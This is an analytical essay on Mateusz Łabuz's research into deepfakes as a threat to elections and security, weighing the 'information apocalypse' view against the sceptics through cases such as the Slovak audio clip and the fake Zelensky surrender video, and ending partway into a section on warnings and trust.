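# Mateusz Łabuz on deepfakes as a threat to national security and democracy

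## Who Łabuz is and where he stands in the dispute over deepfakes

Mateusz Łabuz is a Polish security researcher and former diplomat who studies deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, recordings and videos made with artificial intelligence. He works at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) in Hamburg and has written much of his work on deepfakes with Christopher Nehring, a disinformation researcher. Since about 2018, some philosophers and journalists have warned of an "information apocalypse", in which people can no longer tell true recordings and reports from false ones. Other scholars think this fear is exaggerated. Łabuz and Nehring disagree with both groups. They think deepfakes have not yet decided an election but slowly erode trust, and that exaggerated alarm makes the damage worse.

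Łabuz came to the study of deepfakes from government. According to IFSH's profile *Dr Mateusz Łabuz*, he trained at Poland's Diplomatic Academy, served as a career diplomat in the foreign ministry, took a doctorate on deepfakes at Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany and joined IFSH in November 2024. He also worked at the Polish embassy in Berlin, according to *Mateusz Łabuz*, a profile by the Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a think tank where he is a fellow. His background shows in how he studies deepfakes alongside hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts that mix military and non-military means and often stay below the threshold of open war. He also reads legal texts closely, as one might expect of someone who helped edit a Polish edition of a manual on the law of armed conflict at sea for the ministry's treaty department in 2019. He teaches fact-checking in Kraków, which may explain why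 so much of his writing concerns how people react to fakes.

### What a deepfake is, and what cheap tools changed

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or ...". *On the way to deep fake democracy* (Łabuz and Nehring, 2026), first published in 2024, adopts a draft of this definition that required the content to resemble its subject "appreciably".

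So a misleading photograph that someone cropped by hand is not a deepfake, and neither is a false text. Not every AI picture is a deepfake either. In *Przed waszą erą*, his book for general readers, Łabuz (2026) gives the example of the huge number of portraits that ChatGPT users made in 2025 in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. These are synthetic media, but they imitate a cartoon and fool nobody. He concedes that the line is hard to draw, because some viewers take for real what others immediately see is artificial. The word "existing" is also a problem. A convincing video of an explosion that never took place resembles no existing event, so a literal reader might conclude that the Act does not cover it. In a 2025 article devoted to that word, Łabuz proposes interpreting the definition by its purpose.

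The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" and in 2017 posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses laid over those of the performers. Łabuz thinks this user probably worked with free machine-learning software, and the results were rough. Even so, his forum had close to 90,000 regular followers when Reddit shut it in February 2018. Deepfakes later improved partly because of the generative adversarial network, a design that Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues had proposed in 2014. In this design, one neural network produces images, a second classifies images as real or fake, and the competition between them trains the first to produce better fakes.

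In 2017, a hobbyist had to know how to run such software. Today a user types a request in ordinary language, and a few seconds of recorded speech are enough to copy a voice. Almost anyone can therefore make a deepfake, and the possible victims now include people with a few photographs online as well as film stars. Price matters as much as quality. When a fake costs next to nothing, its maker doesn't need it to be good, or even to succeed, and a government or a campaign team can put out dozens of mediocre ones. Łabuz and Nehring base their position on this use of many mediocre fakes, while the more famous warnings start from the perfect forgery.

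### The case for an information apocalypse

Writers on fake news were already using the phrase "information apocalypse" in 2018. Nina Schick, a political commentator and adviser, applied it to deepfakes in her 2020 book *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse*. She used it to mean a digital environment saturated with disinformation, which she warned deepfakes could bring about. She also reported that the founder of Synthesia, a company that sells synthetic video, had told her such video might make up as much as 90 per cent of all video within three to five years. Europol, the EU's police agency, later cited her book for the figure. The founder was guessing about his own market, and his guess was about how much video would be synthetic, not how much would deceive anyone.

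Philosophers have offered something firmer. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis asks what exactly a viewer loses when fakes multiply, and he answers with a theory of how signals carry information. Roughly, a signal carries information about an event if receiving it changes the probability that the event took place. Bayes' rule shows how this works for a video V that seems to show an event E:

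$$P(E \mid V) = \frac{P(V \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(V \mid E)\,P(E) + P(V \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)}$$

In an invented example, a rumour that a minister took a bribe has a 10 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 50 per cent chance that a video of the handover turns up. If it is false, the chance is 1 per cent, because faking a video is hard. A viewer who sees the video should then put the probability of the bribe at about 85 per cent. If faking becomes easy, and the chance of a video when the rumour is false rises to 20 per cent, the same video supports a probability of only about 22 per cent, even if it is genuine. This harms careful viewers as well as gullible ones, because someone who discounts every video misses many true beliefs while avoiding some false ones.

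Regina Rini's argument, also from 2020, is about testimony, the source of most of what anyone knows about distant events. Recordings have kept testimony honest. A politician who knows that a tape may exist has a reason not to lie about a meeting, and when two accounts clash, a tape can settle the matter. Rini therefore calls recordings an "epistemic backstop", meaning a safeguard for knowledge. If anyone can dismiss a tape as fake, witnesses lose that reason to be honest, even about events that nobody has ever faked. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, considers this the more substantial of the two arguments. Łabuz and Nehring mention it only loosely, using Rini's term for the reduced value of recordings themselves and leaving out her point about witnesses.

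Both arguments show what happens to knowledge if convincing fakes become common relative to genuine recordings, but not how common such fakes are.

### The case that the fear is exaggerated

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, challenges an assumption behind such warnings, that people trust a video because a camera mechanically turns light into an image. Habgood-Coote, a philosopher at Leeds, argues that this trust has always depended on people and their shared norms for filming, editing, labelling and passing on a recording. Viewers of the evening news rely on a camera crew, an editor and a broadcaster who would all face consequences for broadcasting a fabrication. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* contains a short version of the same argument. On this view, deepfakes show that some people break the norms of recording, which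 is bad but no reason to doubt video in general.

Habgood-Coote adds that faked photographs have a long history, so the threat is less new than it looks, and that too many proposed remedies are technical. He doesn't claim that deepfakes are harmless. In the published version, he traces the worry to "a more general class of social problems" about how people organise their ways of knowing things.

This bears on Fallis's calculation, where the damage came from the chance that a video turns up when the event did not happen. That chance depends on who shows the video as well as on what the software can do. A broadcaster that checks its material can keep it near 1 per cent, while an anonymous account lets it rise to 20 per cent or more.

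Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) draw on social science to reach a similar conclusion in *Misinformation reloaded*. They discuss fears that generative AI will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals, and call them all overblown. They argue chiefly that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Falsehoods were already easy to produce, most people see few of them, and the minority who seek them out already had plenty. The three admit that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with strong media, and they want those media strengthened. A later paper, *Don't Panic Yet*, reaches the same conclusion about the 2024 elections.

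### Pollution instead of apocalypse

Łabuz and Nehring say that deepfakes pollute the information environment, and they took the word from Rishi Sunak. Sunak, then the British prime minister and himself the target of a deepfake in 2023, said that deepfakes "pollute the public information ecosystem". The word fits Łabuz and Nehring's view that harm builds up from many deepfakes, none of which has to be decisive. They worry less about one brilliant forgery on the eve of a vote than about a dozen or so mediocre ones on minor issues, which together leave voters distrustful of candidates, parties and the election itself.

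They answer predictions of an apocalypse with their survey of elections and campaigns in 11 countries in 2023, in which they found no result decided by a deepfake. They also reverse a claim by Fallis, who wrote that as deepfakes spread, it may become irresponsible simply to believe that what a video shows took place. They reply that, for now, it is irresponsible simply not to believe it. In terms of the calculation above, they accept Fallis's reasoning but dispute his number.

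They are almost as impatient with the sceptics. They argue that deepfakes may have had some effect on elections even though none has plainly swung one, since harm comes in degrees, and that a decisive case may still occur. They count both Habgood-Coote and Simon, Altay and Mercier among those who underestimate the problem, which is rather harsh on Habgood-Coote, given his stated aims. Their answer to the argument from social verification is also weak. They suggest that the argument may hold for fakes that are easy to spot, but not for hyper-realistic ones. But Habgood-Coote's viewer doesn't need to spot fakes, because the broadcaster does the checking.

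Łabuz's 2026 book contains a better answer, though he doesn't present it as one. He writes that for centuries institutions such as churches, governments and the press decided what reached the public and, despite their faults, partly served as quality control. Recommendation algorithms then took over much of that role and promoted whatever drew clicks. If he is right, the practices Habgood-Coote relies on were weakening before deepfakes arrived, and a clip in a social media feed often has no crew or editor behind it who would face consequences for a lie.

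Łabuz and Nehring insist that the choice between the words "pollution" and "apocalypse" matters. They warn that people who keep hearing that no recording can be trusted may start to reject genuine ones, which would help make the prediction of an apocalypse come true. Simon, Altay and Mercier, from the other camp, give much the same warning.

Łabuz and Nehring also object that nobody who predicts an information apocalypse has said at what point it would begin. The threshold could be a fall in trust in the news by a tenth or by half, or one stolen election or doubt about every election. Without a threshold, a believer can treat any bad sign as the start of the apocalypse and any good year as a delay. The objection is sound, but it also applies to their own claim about "pollution", since they propose no unit for measuring it and no level at which it becomes dangerous. They say that researchers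 can measure the falling value of recordings, but also that no adequate method exists for measuring how deepfakes affect election results. "Pollution" is at least a more modest claim, and a steady link between more fakes and less trust would support it without any threshold. But they also allow that an apocalypse may be the final result of "over-pollution", and that claim does need a threshold.

### From the 2023 articles to *The End of Reality*

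Łabuz began with the law, writing in 2023 about how the AI Act, then still under negotiation, should regulate deepfakes. The pollution article followed in 2024, as did *Information Apocalypse or Overblown Fears*, in which he and Nehring urged a shift of attention from technology to human reactions. Some of his titles from those years sound less calm. IFSH's list of his publications includes a 2024 chapter he wrote alone, *Deepfakes Are Already Here and Already Changing the Game*. In a 2025 commentary he judged that deepfakes put elections at risk, "but Apparently Not in a Direct Way", adding "For Now?" Nehring (2025) asks about a coming "disinformation apocalypse" in the subtitle of *Personalising fakes*, though he opens by stressing how little anyone knows about the effects of AI disinformation.

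The book came out in Poland in May 2026. Its title, literally "Before Your Era", is a play on the Polish phrase for "BC", and its subtitle refers only to the human being in a synthetic world. The German translation is titled *Das Ende der Wirklichkeit* (The End of Reality), and its subtitle refers to the beginning of "post-reality". This language is close to what Łabuz had criticised two years earlier, but publishers often choose the titles of translations, so it is poor evidence of what he thinks.

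The Polish text is better evidence, but it is mixed. Łabuz writes in the introduction that he does not mean to demonise technology, and he discusses its benefits in medicine and for people who have lost their voices. He says synthetic media add "another brick" to a confusion that already had other causes, a view consistent with the 2024 article. But he also writes that they undermine the foundations of people's shared understanding of the world, and that the balance between the human and the synthetic is tipping irreversibly. In 2024 he and Nehring found that people still largely trusted their eyes. He now writes that the old assumption that the camera does not lie has lost its basis, and he cites a 2025 study to argue that people without specialised tools have no chance of telling synthetic faces from real ones.

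So the Polish original already had the darker tone of the German cover. It is harder to say whether the argument has changed too. In these opening parts, Łabuz writes about knowledge, loneliness and human relations with machines. He does not return to the question of whether deepfakes decide elections, and he does not take back his criticism of apocalyptic talk. He may have changed his mind, but the gloomier passages also fit his old view that the fakes were bound to get better and the pollution worse. We cannot tell which from the book's opening, because he and Nehring never said how much pollution would amount to an apocalypse.

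## Have deepfakes changed election results?

Łabuz and Nehring claim that no deepfake has yet decided an election, based on a survey they carried out in December 2023. They identified 85 relevant elections from calendars of major elections for 2023 and 2024. They then searched Google for "deepfake" together with "election" or the name of a country, sorted the results by hand and looked further wherever they found a match. They searched mainly in English and added local news where they could. They found deepfakes from elections or campaigns in 11 countries: the United States, Turkey, Argentina, Poland, Britain, France, India, Bulgaria, Taiwan, Indonesia and Slovakia. They think deepfakes had some effect on the elections in Turkey and Slovakia but did not decide either one.

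They call the sample non-representative and warn that it may miss fakes that only local media reported or that people shared in closed groups. This affects their main claim less, because a deepfake that swung a national election would probably have made the English-language news, but their search was bad at finding small effects. A more serious problem is that five of the 11 countries (the United States, Britain, India, Taiwan and Indonesia) held their national elections in 2024, so no deepfake could have decided them by December 2023. That leaves six countries, and in one of them, France, the only case was a minor Senate candidate who had asked an AI program to beautify her poster.

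Much of what Łabuz and Nehring found was mockery or self-promotion. In Argentina, Sergio Massa's presidential campaign made images of his rival Javier Milei as a zombie, and Milei shared images of Massa as a communist leader. The images Milei shared supposedly reached up to 30 million viewers, but most of the AI content in that campaign was obviously fake. In Poland, the opposition used a clone of the prime minister's voice to read out leaked emails, and the press criticised it. In the United States, a fake video of Hillary Clinton drew almost 900,000 views, although the platform X labelled it as AI-generated. Łabuz and Nehring saw no sign that fakes like these, despite their reach, could have changed a result.

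### Slovakia and Turkey

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a deepfake audio clip appeared on social media. In it, Michal Šimečka of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia seemed to be talking to a journalist, Monika Tódová, about rigging the election by buying votes from the Roma minority. Slovakia restricts campaigning and political reporting for the 48 hours before a vote, and the clip came out during that period. Smer, the party of the pro-Russian politician Robert Fico, won by about five percentage points.

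The polls give little support to the idea that the clip decided the election. Smer already led in most of them. Łabuz and Nehring found a slight movement towards Smer in the last days and no significant fall for Progressive Slovakia. The shifts were about one percentage point, which they accept may be statistical error. To produce a five-point gap by itself, the clip would have had to move one voter in 40 directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, and nobody has shown an effect of that size. Łabuz and Nehring rightly point out, though, that a percentage point can affect which parties can form a coalition, even if it doesn't change who comes first.

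Later research on Slovakia has moved further from the idea that the election was stolen. Nadal and Jančárik argued in 2024 that this idea "appears reductive" because it ignores how many voters wanted what Fico was offering. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who quote them in *Don't Panic Yet*, add that distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling probably explain both why the clip spread and why Smer won. If so, the clip's popularity is poor evidence that it changed votes, since the people most likely to share it were already unlikely to vote for Šimečka.

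In Turkey, the effect is easier to see, but it is less clear that a deepfake caused it. Muharrem İnce, a presidential candidate with about 5 per cent support, withdrew in May 2023, days before the vote, after sexual material that supposedly showed him circulated online. Łabuz and Nehring treat the material as a deepfake and call his withdrawal proof that a "deep porn strategy" works, but they cite no forensic analysis, only a newspaper report whose headline referred to an "alleged sex tape". İnce said the material was fake, but he would have had reason to say so even if it were real. They are more careful about another Turkish video, which seemed to show the main opposition candidate, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, with a leader of a terrorist organisation. Some media called it a deepfake, but Łabuz and Nehring think someone probably merged two separate clips.

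İnce's withdrawal probably didn't change the winner either. He and Kılıçdaroğlu were competing for many of the same opposition voters, so it most likely helped Kılıçdaroğlu, who still lost to President Erdoğan in the run-off. If the material was genuine, or someone faked it without AI, Slovakia is the only remaining case where a deepfake may have affected an election.

### Fakes timed for the last days

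The timing of the two cases worries Łabuz and Nehring most. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "decisional checkpoint" for a short period before an irrevocable decision, such as a vote, when a false claim can do damage that no later correction will undo. Correcting a fake takes time because someone has to establish that it is false, the media have to report this, and the people who heard the fake have to hear the correction. Slovakia had two days for this, and the limits on political reporting made it harder.

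In October 2023, a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the British opposition, swearing at his staff drew nearly 1.5 million hits on X. Łabuz and Nehring think it had much less power to manipulate voters because Labour quickly exposed it and the general election was still months away.

Both the Slovak and the British fakes were audio. Gehringer, Nehring and Łabuz (2024), in *The Influence of Deep Fakes on Elections*, a paper for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, consider audio the greater threat because it is harder to debunk, though they say researchers know little about how persuasive it is. Fact-checkers can't look for errors in lips, shadows or background as they can with video. Poor sound quality doesn't expose a fake either, since people expect secret recordings to sound bad. In 2023 the Indian politician Palanivel Thiagarajan said that a recording in which he seemed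 to accuse his own party of illegal dealings was fake, and later analysis could not establish whether it was. According to BISI's *Deepfakes Vs Democracy*, X refused to take down the Starmer clip, saying it could not verify that the clip was fake.

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated phone calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary election. Gehringer and colleagues estimate that the calls could have reached between 5,000 and 25,000 people and think the effect on the result was probably limited. The political consultant behind the calls later said he had wanted to show that AI needed rules. Just before Bangladesh's election the same month, a deepfake video seemed to show a candidate announcing her withdrawal. In Pakistan, fake recordings of the imprisoned politician Imran Khan discouraged people from voting. Gehringer and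 colleagues suspect that whoever made the Slovak and Bangladeshi fakes may have been testing a method for later use. They add that local elections may be just as exposed, because a fake can reach a larger share of the voters and local candidates get less media attention when they respond.

The fakes in New Hampshire, Bangladesh and Pakistan could also have worked without changing anyone's political opinions. A voter who believes her candidate has withdrawn may stay at home even though she likes that candidate as much as ever.

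### The sceptics' evidence

The best evidence that deepfakes matter little in elections comes from 2024, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay collect counts from many countries. In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. In Bangladesh, by one estimate, deepfakes made up 1.9 per cent of the content fact-checkers examined. About 6 per cent of American election misinformation involved AI, and Meta put AI's share of fact-checked election misinformation on its platforms below 1 per cent. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* also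 cites a global count of 215 cases of deepfake electoral disinformation in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year.

Simon and Altay also explain why even a large number of fakes might achieve little. Voters have often held their loyalties since youth, and campaigns have great difficulty changing them. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on American campaign contact and advertising in general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Their own nine experiments gave the same average. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found only tiny effects on turnout. A deepfake competes with all this advertising for voters' attention, and it usually comes from a source they have less reason to trust.

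This is a strong case against the idea that large numbers of deepfakes will change how millions of people vote, but a weaker one against fakes like the one in Bangladesh. Simon and Altay themselves point out that people quickly accept simple facts from sources they trust, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II. "Your candidate has withdrawn" is also a simple factual claim. Voters may still doubt it if it comes from an unknown account, so the sceptics' point about trust applies, but we can learn little about such fakes from the advertising experiments.

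Their counts also measure how common deepfakes were, not what effect each one had. Even a rare deepfake could still matter if it came at the right moment. Simon and Altay allow for this to some extent. They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but "does not exclude more subtle forms of AI influence", and they want much better data.

### Why small effects are so hard to measure

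With their reply that a deepfake can affect an election without deciding it, Łabuz and Nehring were partly answering a remark quoted in *The Economist* in 2023, that there was still no convincing case of a deepfake making any difference in politics. They are right that a missing measurement does not prove a missing effect, and a little arithmetic shows why. If 1,000 people answer a poll and 20 per cent of them support a party, the margin of error is

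$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{1000}} \approx 0.025$$

or about 2.5 percentage points either way. For a change between two such polls, it rises to about 3.5 points. A fake that cost the party one point would therefore be lost in the noise, and one point is enough to decide a close election.

Averaging many polls would help, but it wouldn't show what caused a change. Fakes circulate alongside true stories, ordinary lies and late campaign events, and nobody can rerun the election without the fake. Łabuz and Nehring can say that the clip in Slovakia was not decisive mainly because Smer won by five points. If Smer had won by half a point, they could not have said either way, so the clean record of elections so far is partly luck.

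The same difficulty weakens their claim that deepfakes had some effect in two countries. If no method can isolate a small effect, they cannot know that there was one in Slovakia. Their wording has also grown more confident without new evidence. In one part of the survey they only "assume some non-key impact" in the two countries, but in the conclusion they call this "safe to assume". In May 2024, Gehringer and colleagues wrote that deepfakes had "a measurable effect" in both elections, though they also complained in the same paper that nobody has a proper method for measuring such effects. They would have done better to say that an effect was plausible in Slovakia, and that there was a clear effect in Turkey but perhaps not from a deepfake.

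Experiments avoid part of the problem, because researchers can compare people who saw a fake with people who did not. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 people and found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks by journalists reduced the damage. This supports Łabuz and Nehring's view that a fake can hurt its target and that timely corrections matter. But participants in an experiment are shown the video, whereas many voters would never come across it, and people who think less of a politician may still vote for them.

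### The evidence since 2024

The evidence from 2025 is mostly similar. CoverStory's *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* (2025) reported that AI-generated fakes had increased ahead of the Philippine elections in May, but that "cheapfakes", made with simple editing or false captions, were still more common. The AI fakes included a speech in Mandarin attributed to Vice-President Sara Duterte and a statement about her father's arrest attributed to the basketball player LeBron James.

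*A new face of political advertising* (2025) examined what Germany's major parties and their youth organisations posted on Instagram in the six weeks before the 2025 federal election. It reports that the far-right AfD used far more AI-generated images than the other parties, and that these were mostly photorealistic and often had no clear label. The researchers raise the possibility that the images deceived voters, but they did not study the people who saw them.

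Łabuz's 2025 commentary, with its cautious "For Now?", is also consistent with this. His policy paper with Alisha Butala and Nehring covers the 2024 campaigns. Its press release (Business Wire, 2025) is more dramatic, describing generative AI as "a significant source of disinformation, eroding trust in democratic institutions". Even there, the stated harm is to trust, not to any particular result. *Brave New Ballot*, from IFES, an organisation that supports elections worldwide, also warns against relaxing just because early evidence shows small effects, and points first to the volume of synthetic content. That is a sensible reason to keep watching, but volume alone doesn't show that anyone's vote changed.

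### Deepfakes that politicians make of themselves

Politicians also use the technology to make themselves look good. Videos of the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, singing popular songs each got several million views, and AI translated his speeches into Indian languages other than Hindi. In Indonesia's 2024 campaign, an avatar of the former president Suharto, who died in 2008, appeared in political advertising. Imran Khan's supporters used AI to produce speeches by him while he was in prison.

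Some writers call such material "softfakes", because it flatters a candidate and seems less harmful than a smear. Much of it would not count as deepfakes under the AI Act's definition, since few people believe Modi recorded the songs. The same is true of what Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* calls "fanfakes", which show a favourite politician as, say, a superhero or an angel. An AI translation is different, because a voter who hears a candidate speak her language fluently may reasonably think he knows it.

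In *Political Advertising With the Use of Deep Fakes*, Łabuz and Strnad (2025) judge such advertising by three functions that the political theorist Jane Mansbridge and her colleagues gave public debate in a democracy. Roughly, debate should help people form well-informed opinions (the epistemic function), encourage them to respect one another (the ethical function) and include everyone on equal terms (the democratic function). Łabuz and Strnad think deepfakes could improve inclusion, especially for people whose languages politicians don't usually use. But they argue that the manipulation can damage the other two functions. Voters can't judge a candidate well if software created the energy, charm or fluency they see.

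Maria Pawelec, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, and Łabuz go further in a 2026 article and reject the word "softfake". The uses they list include flawless avatars, endorsements by dead people and advertising tailored to each voter. They argue that these can deceive people as much as hostile fakes, and that some offend human dignity. They also think such uses split up political debate. The danger is clearest with personalised advertising, because if a candidate's avatar makes a different promise to every voter, opponents and the press can't easily hold the candidate to any of them.

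Simon and Altay are less troubled. They call some of these uses problematic but point out that posters and cartoons have always turned politics into simple and often misleading images. They also quote two other writers' judgement that Indian campaigns mostly used AI constructively in 2024, above all to reach voters in more languages. That is a good defence of an openly labelled translation, but not of an endorsement from Suharto, who could not agree to it. Pawelec and Łabuz's objection also doesn't depend on proving that softfakes win votes, so the lack of a way to measure effects on elections doesn't weaken it.

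Pawelec and Łabuz's objection to the word "softfake" itself is harder to assess. They fear it could make the public and politicians indifferent to digital manipulation and so hinder regulation. Łabuz had earlier objected to "apocalypse" for the opposite reason, that it frightens people too much. The two objections are consistent, but both assume that the name people give to a fake changes how they react to it. Researchers could test this by showing people the same video under different names.

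## Deepfakes in war and crises, and the damage to trust

A deepfake from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine contained a false order to surrender. In a war, such an order could do harm within hours, whereas a false claim in an election campaign usually has days or weeks to do so.

### The fake surrender of March 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 2 March, the Ukrainian government warned that Russia might use a deepfake to claim that President Volodymyr Zelensky had surrendered, according to The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering*. Two weeks later, hackers put a fake message of surrender from him on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24 during a live broadcast. Thalen reported in *Hackers drop deepfake of Zelenskyy ordering troops to surrender* that a matching video also appeared on the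 website of the Ukrainian tabloid Segodnya. Reports differ on whether the video also ran on Ukraine 24.

In the video, a figure resembling Zelensky said that being president had not been easy and that things had only got worse. The figure advised Ukraine's defenders to lay down their weapons and go home to their families. The fake was poor. The head did not seem to belong to the body, and a researcher quoted by Fortune (2022) said Ukrainians ridiculed both the picture and the sound. Zelensky quickly recorded his own video, in which he called the fake a "childish provocation" and told the Russians to lay down their own arms, according to Detector Media's *Zelensky said it was difficult to be president and announced Ukraine's capitulation*. Arab News' *Zelenskyy deepfake video goes viral, reflecting troubling new wave of disinformation* reports that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube then acted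 to remove the fake. The press blamed the Russian government, which has not claimed responsibility.

The case supports warning people about fakes in advance and responding quickly when they appear. Ukraine had told people what to expect, and Zelensky was alive, free and able to appear on camera. He replied before the fake could do much damage. Chesney and Citron would call this moment a decisional checkpoint, since a soldier who surrenders can't easily take it back.

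The failure of the fake Zelensky video is weak evidence about how better fakes would fare. The video was bad, people had been expecting it, and Zelensky answered at once, so nobody can say which of these made it fail. Poor quality alone might have been enough. Zelensky's reply also worked because viewers could see which video was real. If the fake had looked as good as the reply, they would have seen two convincing videos of the president giving opposite orders and needed another way to tell which was real.

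Viewers can normally check who is showing a video, which is the safeguard Habgood-Coote relies on, but here the hackers used the name of a real news outlet. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust*, point out that the hack undermined this usual sign of trustworthiness. Ukraine 24 limited the damage by immediately putting out a statement, which it could not have done if it had lost control of all its channels.

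Łabuz and Nehring's 2024 survey covers only elections, so it leaves out the Zelensky video. In *Regulating Deep Fakes in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Łabuz (2023) cited a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that spread on social media in May 2023 and caused brief losses on the New York Stock Exchange. He used this example to argue that the European Parliament was wrong to limit its draft definition of deepfakes to depictions of people. He wrote that fake pictures of war damage, military equipment or desecrated religious symbols could also start unrest, and that some states have allegedly already used falsified satellite images.

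The Pentagon image worked briefly, while the Zelensky video failed. Traders can sell within seconds, before any government can issue a denial, but a soldier who hears of a surrender can wait for his commander to confirm it. The harm a fake does in a crisis therefore depends on how fast its audience has to act as well as on how good it looks.

### Doubt without a deepfake

Chesney and Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. They expect it to grow as the public learns more about deepfakes. Without needing an actual deepfake, the liar persuades people that a false video could easily have turned up, so that, in terms of Fallis's calculation, even a genuine one proves little.

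Gehringer and colleagues give two examples. When large crowds demonstrated against racism in Germany, politicians and supporters of the far-right AfD falsely claimed that pictures of the crowds were AI-generated. In 2023, a lawyer defending Tesla in a Los Angeles court over a fatal accident questioned whether a statement attributed to Elon Musk was authentic. Some people may be willing to believe such excuses. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments from 2020 with 5,724 Americans. One of the researchers, Christopher Lucas, said the results fitted the idea that people are more likely to doubt a scandal if it harms their own party, whatever the evidence.

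The most dramatic example in Łabuz's work comes from Gabon, and he and his co-authors describe it carelessly. Łabuz and Nehring write that the military launched a coup in late 2018 because of rumours that a video message from President Ali Bongo was a deepfake and that Bongo was dead. The paper with Gehringer dates the coup to 2019 and says the rumour "was enough to trigger" it. Soldiers tried to seize power on 7 January 2019, about a week after Bongo's New Year address, and failed the same day. Bongo was alive and, according to Gehringer and colleagues, the video was genuine.

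The rumour may well have encouraged the plotters, but "enough" is too strong, because Bongo had been abroad for more than two months after falling ill and people already had reason to wonder whether he could still govern. The case also isn't a typical liar's dividend, since those who doubted the video may have sincerely believed it was fake. The comparison with Zelensky is more useful, as both presidents appeared on video to show that they were still in charge. People believed Zelensky, who had been visible throughout the invasion, but some doubted Bongo's genuine video after his long absence.

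Doubt also spread in October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel. The Israeli government published a photograph of children killed in the attack, and online users accused it of making the picture with AI, citing the result of deepfake detection software. The photograph was genuine, but the argument, which Łabuz and Nehring say involved millions of people, had shifted from the attack to the software.

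Detection tools make this kind of mistake easy. For example, a tool that wrongly flags only 2 per cent of genuine pictures would produce about 100 false alarms from 5,000 genuine photographs of a war. Anyone who wants to discredit one side can then pick the most useful ones. A screenshot of a false alarm looks like technical proof to someone who doesn't know how many pictures passed the test.

Łabuz and Nehring conclude that the mere existence of good deepfake technology can serve as a weapon of propaganda. They think this is one thing that people who predicted an information apocalypse got right. Their examples support the conclusion about propaganda, though the Gabon case supports it less than they suggest. The examples don't establish how often people succeed in dismissing a genuine recording as fake, because a list of striking cases leaves out the many genuine recordings that were accepted.

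### Do many mediocre fakes add up?

Łabuz and Nehring claim that many mediocre fakes could add up to general distrust. Gehringer and colleagues explain how this could happen. They argue that most political deepfakes are made to smear, distract and disrupt rather than win support for a candidate. A fake can do this without looking real if it has a clear, memorable emotional message. They add that labelling content as AI-made does not stop people from sharing and believing it.

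A few weeks before Bulgaria's regional elections in October 2023, a deepfake video showed Prime Minister Nikolai Denkov explaining an odd investment scheme involving the Russian oil company Lukoil. The main Bulgarian media quickly exposed it. Łabuz and Nehring think that if the video affected the elections at all, it discouraged people from voting by making them more disenchanted with politics. On this view, a deepfake can make people a little more cynical even when it fails to deceive them. That is plausible, but they haven't measured the effect.

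Łabuz and Nehring rely mostly on surveys for the general claim. In one American survey, 77 per cent of respondents said they had seen deepfakes of political candidates, and over 40 per cent reported feeling sceptical or misled. In another survey, more than 70 per cent of respondents in Britain and Germany who understood the technology said they were worried about its effect on elections. They also cite a study in which people who had seen deepfakes were more sceptical of news on social media.

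These figures show that people are worried, but not that deepfakes caused the worry. People who already distrust the news may be quicker to notice fakes, or to call something a fake. The 77 per cent figure is also surprisingly high compared with the small number of deepfakes that researchers found in actual campaigns. Some respondents may have seen deepfakes only in news reports about them, or may have counted ordinary edited videos.

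In war, it is also hard to attribute a loss of trust to deepfakes, because much of the misinformation is simpler material. Twomey and colleagues write that most misinformation in the first days of the invasion consisted of old footage from earlier fighting in Ukraine. Ukraine's defence ministry shared a popular clip of a Ukrainian fighter jet that came from a video game. Someone who later learned that the clip was false might well trust war footage less, even though it was not a deepfake.

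Professional checking can also keep much of the false material away from the public. The American broadcaster CBS rejected about 900 videos that supposedly showed events in Gaza in autumn 2023, and said it would need more staff. Łabuz and Nehring accept that the checking was effective but expensive. They don't say how many of the 900 were deepfakes and how many were old or mislabelled clips.

Łabuz and Nehring believe that both deepfakes and alarm about them lower trust, but surveys can't separate the two causes. Reducing the number of deepfakes would help if they cause the distrust, but a campaign against them could make it worse if the warnings are the cause. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and record which fakes and warnings each person saw.

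### Do repeated warnings lower trust?

Łabuz and Nehring write that research has "already proved" that regularly repeated warnings reduce trust, cause excessive scepticism and lead people to label more real material as fake. They cite two studies, but neither tested repeated warnings.

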